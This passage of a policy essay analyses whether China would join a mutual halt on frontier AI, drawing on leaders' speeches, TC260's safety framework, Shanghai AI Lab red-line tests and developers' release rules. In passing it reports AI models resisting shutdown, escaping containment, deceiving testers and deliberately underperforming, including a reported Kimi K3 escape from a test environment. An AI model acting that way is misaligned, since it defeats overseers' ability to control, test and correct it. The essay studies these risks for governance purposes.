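Even if Party leaders trust their engineers, they need to be able to stop the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests for whether a model has become too dangerous. These tests are of little use to a developer that can't stop when a model fails one. They also argue that a controllable AI would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. This should worry Party leaders in particular, because an obedient superintelligence could help a rival faction or an ambitious general overthrow them.

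### What if they fear America more?

Chinese leaders might believe in the danger and still think American domination would be as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who felt that way might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

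In the illustration, this means changing the value of being left behind from −10 to −100, the same as a catastrophe. China would then never stop while America raced, unless it thought joining the race made catastrophe certain. But if America stopped, China would still prefer to stop at risks of 10% and 15%, because stopping is still worth 0 and racing −1. The fear of domination therefore rules out stopping alone, but not a deal.

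It does make the deal much harder to reach. China would have to be almost 99% sure that America had stopped, up from 80%. Leaders like these would want inspections far more than reassurance, and would especially fear secret cheating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the objection by questioning the fear of being dominated by a rival. They think domination may require a very large lead, which would be difficult to build and keep. A government that accepted this would have less reason to race. Roussel and colleagues find the same effect in their model. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, with the two states still level, the threshold for a joint pause drops from about 1.6 to 0.8. American officials who say that whoever wins AI wins everything are raising Beijing's estimate of that advantage.

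### Would China change its mind after catching up?

Some people think China's interest in restraint would last only while it was behind. In a discussion that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had spent almost a decade in China called its talk of safe AI "sour grapes". The commenter thought China gave up nothing by praising caution because it was nowhere near building anything significant, and that if it had been closer, it would have been promising to lead the world into a prosperous future with AGI.

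This is a good reason not to read much into speeches. Restraint that requires China to give something up, such as cancelling a model that a company could have sold, would be better evidence.

The game theory doesn't support the rest of the objection, though. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind has the most to gain from racing while the leader pauses. As it catches up, less fear is enough to make it agree to a joint pause, and even less would be enough if it took the lead. But each state in the model chooses only once, so the model can't show what happens when a country joins a pause to stop the gap from growing, works on its chips in the meantime, and leaves when it is ready. A real agreement would need to cover that possibility.

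The illustration gives both countries 0 if they stop, but a halt today would leave China in second place. Suppose that this is worth −3 to Beijing. If racing alone carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, it is worth −1, so China would rather race even after America had stopped. Either of two changes would reverse this. China's leaders could come to believe that the chance was 12%, which would lower the value of racing alone to −3.2. Or Washington could add something to the deal that was worth more than 2 to China, for example by relaxing some of its chip controls.

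## What do Chinese leaders say about losing control of AI?

The argument from self-interest works only if the Party's leaders believe that AI could escape their control. Outsiders can't observe those beliefs directly, but they can read the leaders' public statements. The most senior leader to raise the subject is Xi Jinping.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference, an annual government-sponsored event in Shanghai. In his speech, published by China Daily as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that "we must" constantly refine measures to "forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

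Most of the speech was about the benefits of AI. Xi called it a rare, historic opportunity, promised developing countries 5,000 training places, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Right after the line about human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials often make about American technology controls. He didn't name any kind of system too dangerous to build, or any test result that should make a developer stop.

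Even so, specialists noticed a change. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the same fear about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of a speech, if at all, whereas Xi made it the second of his four main points. He had also spent time on it at a national science conference a few days earlier.

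It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati notes that Chinese policy has called for "controllable" AI for years, and that the word can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. But she sees no clear sign that Chinese leaders share the main worry of AI safety researchers abroad, that a very capable model might pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader concern about people giving up their judgement and power to machines.

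### The premier, the vice premier and the ambassador

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, spoke at the same conference in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to an archived news report, News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. He listed a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the problems, and called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible".

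That last remark appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of Chinese statements about cooperating on AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The list also includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025. Ding warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores, and said China was ready to discuss robust rules through the United Nations.

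Ding's warning supports the argument for a joint halt better than Li's or even Xi's, because Ding blamed the danger on the AI race.

The most specific statement comes from a more junior official, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations. MIRI quotes him telling the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He wanted to ensure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments".

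Zhang was describing the relevant kind of loss of control. But his remark is about having a stop button, and a government that has one might still refuse to use it.

### What worries the security minister

If the Party saw AI itself as a threat to its rule, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, would be a natural person to raise the alarm, because his ministry hunts spies and guards the political system. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, he published a long article about AI in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration.

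*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Bloomberg, 2026) calls the intelligence chief's article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) counts six main risks in the article, including a threat to the regime's security.

That threat comes from people. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that "hostile forces" were using automated accounts and AI-generated text, images and video to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. He wrote that AI endangers China's critical infrastructure by making weaknesses in computer systems easier to find. He also wrote that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and that careless Chinese users help them by putting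 sensitive material into foreign AI products. His other worries included foreign restrictions on technology, laws that can't keep up, and algorithms that might decide battles.

Bloomberg concludes that Chen sees AI's risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Neither Bloomberg nor China Daily mentions a warning about an AI that its makers can't stop.

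Fears like these give the Party little reason to halt its own frontier projects. The obvious response to an enemy with better AI is to build better AI at home, and Chen recommends more research into chips and software as well as closer monitoring and new laws. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as its "primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

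He was already thinking this way in April, when he wrote about threats to China in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists his six categories of threat, which include foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the technology contest between great powers.

### Do officials hear the same thing at home?

Ding, Li and Zhang were all speaking to foreigners. Xi's conference speech had a foreign audience too, though Arcesati thinks he was also addressing the nation. It matters what leaders tell their own officials, because a leader who wants to look responsible abroad might talk about runaway AI there and never mention it to them.

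Outsiders usually see only a summary of what Xi tells the Politburo, so the public record is limited. In April 2025, he told a Politburo study session on AI that China should mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and put practical applications first. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he also called for development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". These remarks are much closer to Chen's article than to Ding's warning.

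But Xi has raised loss of control with Party leaders as well as foreigners. He did so at the Politburo session of January 2026, though he wasn't yet talking about AI in particular.

Chinese technical documents go further. TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the framework's second version, from September 2025. They describe the document as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

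The third version came out in September 2026, the same month as Chen's article. MIRI quotes a passage in which TC260 describes a "self-accelerating trend" of AI learning and improving itself, and asks whether AI might develop faster than people can anticipate or control. The document lists disobedience and deception among the risks. It also mentions industry reports that models have resisted shutdown, escaped containment, or deliberately done badly on tests.

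This is very close to what Western safety researchers fear, and it is more detailed than anything in Xi's speech. Some people in the Chinese system therefore understand the danger well and have described it in writing for a domestic audience. But a standards committee can't order a national halt, and the document doesn't show that anyone on the Standing Committee has absorbed its contents.

### The scientists

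Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, three of the best-known Chinese scholars to warn about AI, help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. MIRI describes the association, which dates from 2025, as China's own AI safety institute. The association presents AI governance as a matter for every country.

Yao said in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and he called for attention to existential risks. At a public discussion with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Xue complained that existing AI agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

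Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has given the strongest warnings. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He has compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants. At the discussion with Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

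Zeng has also said some of this in China's official press. *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026) excerpts his interview with a commentator at People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. He said that AI must not become an arms race, and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. He thought it "better to slow down a bit" and make AI safe than to rush into something irreversible. The excerpts came with a note that the views weren't necessarily those of China Daily.

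A Chinese scientist can argue for slower AI development in official media. Because the Party controls the press, this suggests that the leadership doesn't regard the idea as disloyal, though it doesn't show that the leadership agrees.

The scientists' influence is easiest to see in technical work. TC260's list of dangers resembles theirs, and Sheehan and Singer treat the framework as a product of expert opinion. The scientists' influence on top leaders is harder to establish. Xi began to speak of losing control of AI three years after Zeng's warning at the United Nations, and the scientists may have contributed to that. But Lu offers another explanation, that officials regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind, and pay more attention now that those models are approaching the frontier. None of the scientists' public statements shows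 that a Chinese leader has changed a decision on their advice.

### Did Beijing reject a slowdown?

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon backed a slowdown too. Two days after the essay appeared, someone asked about it at the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press conference, which gave Beijing a chance to say what it thought of slowing down.

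The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him as saying all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

In the remarks Xinhua quotes, Guo neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown. But according to Rao's headline, Beijing rejected American calls to slow development, and NDTV Profit reported that China had "pushed back against calls to slow" it. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) more accurately reports that the ministry objected to Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI.

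A Global Times editorial published the day before Guo spoke was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times objected to Amodei's chip controls and his measures against distillation and theft, and accused him of wanting to strangle China's AI before negotiating a slowdown.

The editorial also treated loss of control as a real danger, and used it to argue for including China. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial's claim that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in global AI development.

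A day later, the newspaper published a longer report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), in which an expert dismissed Amodei's remarks as inappropriate, hostile and groundless. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) identifies the expert as Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy. Xiang complained that Amodei admits pacing will need China's cooperation but also wants to hold China back and widen the American lead.

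Another of the paper's experts, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In April 2025, Xiao had argued that the United States and China should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI", a remark MIRI includes in its list. These positions are compatible, because someone can take the danger seriously and still be suspicious of an American company that proposes to deal with it by keeping chips from its competitors.

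The reports disagree about what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony". An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, says the ministry was answering the American accusations about distillation, and that it accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. In both accounts, the ministry objected to American dominance, not to the idea of slower progress.

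No official quoted in this coverage rejected the idea of a mutual slowdown, but nobody in Beijing took it up either. The criticism was of a plan that came with chip controls and a longer American lead. If the government had wanted a mutual slowdown, Guo could have said that China would slow down if the United States did the same and dropped the controls. Instead, he talked about developing AI. He may have been leaving the matter for Xi and Trump, who were due to meet ten days later, or the government may not have had a position.

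Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation would look like if America wants to cooperate on safety but keeps China away from the best computing power.

Some Chinese engineers distrust American companies just as much. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. He keeps working because he believes other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He thinks everyone in the race is bent on destroying themselves, yet he feels he has to join in.

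### Promising signals or cheap talk?

MIRI thinks these statements show that China wants to coordinate. It argues in its memo that China has been consistently willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, and it quotes people from the president down to university researchers. These quotes are useful evidence against the claim that Chinese officials have never considered the danger.

But MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, so its list can't show how typical they are. Its quotation from Xi ends at "always under human control" and leaves out the next sentence, his complaint about national security. The memo's October edition includes TC260's September document but not Chen's article or the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei, both published that month. The July edition introduced Xi's remark as a warning that AI "could escape human control", which is a little stronger than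 what he said, but MIRI had removed that phrase by October.

A sceptic would call the statements cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that require no sacrifice and don't bind the sender, so that an insincere government can send them as well as a sincere one. Talking about safety also helps China abroad. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the intended audience for Beijing's proposals at the 2026 conference was developing countries that fear being left out of the AI economy, not Washington. Lu thinks Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns about safety as Chinese companies compete for foreign markets. If talk of cooperation persuaded Washington to relax its chip controls, China would gain a lot without giving anything up.

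A wish to impress foreigners explains Li's speech well, and probably Ding's. It doesn't obviously explain why Xi would raise loss of control at a Politburo study session, or why TC260 would describe models that resist shutdown in a framework for China's own industry.

According to Lu, Chinese leaders said more about safety as Chinese models improved. If they praised caution only because China was behind, they should have said less. But Lu doesn't know whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic", and a country that hopes to lead the world in AI has its own reasons to sound responsible.

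Even if the leaders are sincere, they haven't said how likely they think a catastrophe is. Xi could have given the same speech whether he put the chance at 2% or 10%. In the worked example above, a government that put it at 2% would race whatever America did, while one that put it at 10% might join a halt.

None of the statements commits China to stop developing anything. The closest is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. That rules out one use of AI but doesn't limit how capable developers can make their models. Zeng asked for slower development, but he has no power to bring it about. Xi has that power, but he has asked for both speed and stability. A statement from Xi naming a test result that would make China halt a training run would have meant much more, because foreigners could then have held him to it.

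## Does Beijing restrain its own AI developers?

Xi has said nothing that commits him to stopping a model, so how his government treats its own companies is better evidence. To halt a dangerous AI project for its own reasons, Beijing would need the power to stop a large private company in the middle of valuable work, and there is little doubt that it has this power. It would also need to be willing to use it to prevent a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet.

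### Ant Group

Ant Group, a payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company had ever raised in its first sale of shares to the public. On 24 October, Ma gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

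A campaign against technology companies followed. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after its shares began trading in New York. The government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects that month, which wiped out most of a large industry. By most estimates, investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion.

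Regulators did have a safety argument against Ant. The company arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left nearly all the risk with other lenders, so a wave of defaults would have hit the banks. But regulators also wanted to rein in monopolies and control data, and the timing suggests that Ma's defiance mattered. None of these motives resembles a fear that a technology might escape human control.

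The campaign also didn't last. Officials eased off as the economy weakened, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Beijing can stop a company overnight, but a pause in frontier AI would have to last for years, even as growth suffered.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes can pass to later generations, and scientists around the world condemned him. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026), an essay from Foreign Affairs, the Chinese government first hailed the work as a breakthrough, then punished him.

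On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China already had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. Legislators added one in December 2020, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited embryo can face up to seven years in prison. The new civil code, in force since January 2021, also covers research on human genes and embryos.

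Ethics rules for the rest of science came later. Since December 2023, they have required an extra expert review for some AI research, including work on highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting people's safety. In July 2024, the science ministry issued guidelines against clinical research that edits human genes in ways that can be inherited.

This is closer to a safety halt than the Ant case was. China outlawed something its own scientists could do, and no foreign government had to threaten sanctions. The Foreign Affairs essay credits international criticism for the ban, including a resolution by American senators that called for cooperation, which makes it a modest example of persuasion.

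But gene-edited babies were an easy case, because they earned China no money and gave it no military advantage. The government also acted only after the twins had been born. If it waited until an AI model had escaped its developers' control, it might be unable to regain control.

### What the AI rules are for

China has more AI regulation than the United States, but most of it deals with other dangers.

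| Measure | Date | Main concern | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Political content, data and users' rights | Binding on services offered to the public |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Support for AI and general oversight of its risks | Binding, but without limits on what a model may be able to do |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Agents that misbehave or get out of control | Guidelines; a mandatory standard is in preparation |
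| Rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Addiction and emotional dependence | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Everything from biased answers to loss of control | Guidance only |
| Draft export controls on AI | October 2026 | Cyberattacks and the loss of strategic technology | Not yet in force |

The Interim Measures have had the most effect on companies. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must register the algorithm and submit a safety assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company writes at least 2,000 questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it should not answer.

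The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other categories include discrimination, false information and invasion of privacy.

These checks have delayed a leading company's launch by five months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the rules had taken effect and regulators had approved it. But approval depended largely on what the chatbot might tell people, and Baidu could keep improving the model while it waited.

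The law doesn't cover a model that a company only uses internally. The draft of April 2023 had no clear exemption for research, but the final version exempts developers who don't offer a service to the Chinese public. In an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, technology analyst Poe Zhao notes that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. But no independent evaluator has a right to stay in the laboratory while a model trains.

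This is a serious gap if the worry is loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 did so during an internal test, so an inspection before public launch would have come too late.

### How loss of control entered the rules

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, traces that risk through successive versions of the safety framework. In September 2024, the drafters wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. The new version also covered AI's help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

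The standards committee TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version warns of models deceiving testers and resisting shutdown.

But TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes promoting AI innovation the first priority and calls for regulators to tolerate some mistakes while companies experiment. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A company could conclude from this that building more Chinese AI would make China safer.

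Zhao points out TC260 asks developers to check safety during training but cannot make them do it. Some of the advice may become law. The Standard's version of the Reuters report adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the safety standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

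Under the May 2026 policy, agent developers should improve how they detect, block and recover from misbehaviour, and users should keep the final decision. These controls are useful once a system is in operation, but none specifies when a company should stop making its next model stronger.

### The Shanghai tests

The best-known Chinese attempt to say when a company should stop is a risk management framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in 2025, along with test results for 18 language models.

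The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model is between the two lines, its developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

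Testers judge how close a model is to a line by what the model can do, who might misuse it, and where it operates. For instance, detailed knowledge of a pathogen is more dangerous in a model that a terrorist can download and run privately than in one that a company monitors on its own servers.

Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, looked at seven areas of risk:

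- hacking;
- biological and chemical dangers;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that runs beyond human control;
- deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

No model crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. On self-replication and deception, most models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached yellow. The Foreign Affairs essay adds that the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models.

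These results make it harder to interpret the lack of any halt. If no model has crossed a red line, even a government that fully intended to enforce the framework would have had no reason to stop anyone.

But the tests are from July 2025, and models have become much stronger since. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas, adds harder hacking tests and looks at agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the private Beijing company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal settings that a model learns in training. The Shanghai framework is meant to catch this kind of behaviour, though the escape doesn't prove that the model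 crossed a red line.

Chinese developers don't have to follow the framework. The laboratory can publish a bad result, but it can't order Moonshot or Alibaba to stop training.

### One developer's red lines

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai adapted the framework for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing red and yellow lines but recommends that open-weight developers react to warning signs earlier. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor users, restore safeguards that someone has removed, or withdraw the model. The new framework therefore adds a fourth consideration, how well society could cope with misuse.

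Their framework doesn't examine loss of control in detail, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing model weights makes it worse. That is reasonable for a guide to releasing models, but loss of control is the main danger a pause is meant to prevent.

Three Z.ai employees helped write the guide, so at least one leading Chinese developer takes the idea of red lines seriously. The guide also describes Z.ai as an early pioneer of AGI with an "AGI mission". Z.ai evidently sees no contradiction between this mission and red lines, and there may not be one if the company would really stop at a red line, but helping to write the guide doesn't bind it to do so.

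### Has a Chinese company held back a model?

Chinese companies became more cautious in the second half of 2026. As recently as December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests.

By November 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had deliberately made their models worse at hacking, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August.

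Tencent's Hy4 is the clearest case. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company left out training material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but kept material on finding and fixing flaws. Tencent released the model on 4 November and promised to publish the weights later, with a safety report.

This is real restraint, because Tencent gave up a skill that some customers would have paid for. It also held back the weights, at least for a while. But it went ahead with the launch, and neither report mentions any Chinese company that postponed a launch or stopped a training run because a model was dangerous.

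Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its newest flagship model is harder to interpret. The company sells access to its models, so it has commercial reasons to stop people from running them for free. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian defence think tank, notes that Qwen-3.7 was already closed, and that Alibaba announced in July that Qwen-3.8 would be open. Because Alibaba has switched back and forth, it is probably not acting on safety alone.

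DeepSeek went further in December and published rules for its own releases. It assesses each model separately for hacking, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels:

- A model weaker than the best open-weight model may go online, and DeepSeek may publish its weights.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but is still behind the world's best, needs a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before DeepSeek publishes the weights, it must also test the model without its guardrails.
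- If a model reaches the world frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show an adequate margin of safety.

The weakness in this scheme is that its levels depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor releases a dangerous model, DeepSeek can assign the lowest level to a model of its own that is almost as dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because a second model with similar dangers adds less risk than the first. But if every company reasoned this way, the whole industry could become more dangerous without anyone stopping.

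Inc. Russia reports that, under the policy, DeepSeek may also postpone publishing a model's weights, replace the model with another version or limit what it can do. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes the policy document, in which the company says that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often how and on what conditions. DeepSeek hasn't announced that it will withhold any particular model.

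### Beijing's own limits stop at the border

The companies' new caution about hacking followed a government proposal. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping from test environments or copying itself, unless it is already public.

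Other frontier models would need an export licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 calculations in training, or placed in the top ten of a major ranking. Kimi K3 is already over the parameter limit.

Chinese officials have now written down the kinds of threshold that a pause agreement might use. But under the draft, a company could still build a model that copies itself and use it inside China. A government mainly worried about losing control would care at least as much about what happens in its own laboratories.

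Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the controls are more like American chip controls than a safety halt. They might still make AI safer, because a company that wants to publish its weights abroad now has a reason to avoid training its models in dangerous skills.

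### Would anyone know?

Beijing might already have stopped a dangerous project in secret. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but needn't tell the public. Many don't publish details of their safety tests. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, but took it down and now sends new findings to state databases.

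So the lack of a known halt is weaker evidence about China than it would be about America, where OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents. But it would be just as wrong to assume that secret halts have happened.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight models. In that case, she says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she expects the government to respond as it did to COVID-19, clamping down without sharing what happened. Beijing might then restrain its own companies while leaving the rest of the world unaware of the danger that prompted it to act.

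### The push for speed

While regulators add safeguards, other parts of the state are pushing for more AI. In August 2025, the State Council launched its "AI Plus" policy to bring AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. The council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to take the lead in the industrial use of AI.

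The government also set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI fund in January 2025, and two months later announced a much larger venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. But the AI fund is less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone has said it will spend.

The most ambitious goals come from the companies. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. DeepSeek and Z.ai also say they are trying to build it.

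### Is China racing?

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. The recommendation makes most sense if China is also trying to build AGI. Others think Beijing mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and that Americans are projecting their own ambitions onto China.

The published policy fits the second view better. AI Plus sets targets for how many people and businesses use AI, but none for how intelligent the best model should be. China also has few advanced chips and spreads them among many companies. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably gather as many as it could in one place. Beijing could be doing this secretly, but a project that large would be hard to hide.

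Still, the two goals overlap. A factory that replaces engineers with AI agents needs capable agents, and the company that supplies them has to keep improving its models. Wide use also brings in revenue and data for training the next model. China could get close to superintelligence without its leaders ever deciding to race for it.

In that case, the companies are racing and the government is letting them. As the Ant case shows, it could stop them. It may not have done so because Chinese leaders don't think the danger is close, because they think stopping would only help America, or because they welcome the race as long as companies obey the censors. We can't tell these explanations apart from Beijing's record at home, because no Chinese frontier model is publicly known to have been both very valuable and clearly out of control.

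The difference affects how much Beijing would give up in a pause. If it mainly wants wide use of AI, it could stop training stronger models and still spend years deploying the existing ones. If it wants superintelligence first, a pause would mean giving up the goal itself. Either way, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have to put off building what they say they exist to build, and Beijing hasn't publicly asked any of them to do that.

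## What does China's record on weapons and dangerous technology show?

As far as anyone knows, China has never given up a valuable AI model, but for decades other governments have asked it to give up dangerous technologies. It stopped testing nuclear weapons, promised not to export certain missiles, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but it has refused every request to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal.

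How much we can learn from each case depends on what China gave up, what it already had by then, who pressured or paid it, and whether it kept its word.

### Nuclear testing

Weapons designers test a new warhead to find out whether it works. A country that stops testing can keep its old designs, but will struggle to develop very different ones. Of the five cases, a halt to nuclear testing is the most like a pause in training stronger AI models.

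In January 1994, governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. China had promised to help finish it by 1996, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a report by the Chinese arms control specialist Zou Yunhua. But China didn't want to finish any earlier. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) explains that China wanted to keep testing, which it did six times during the talks.

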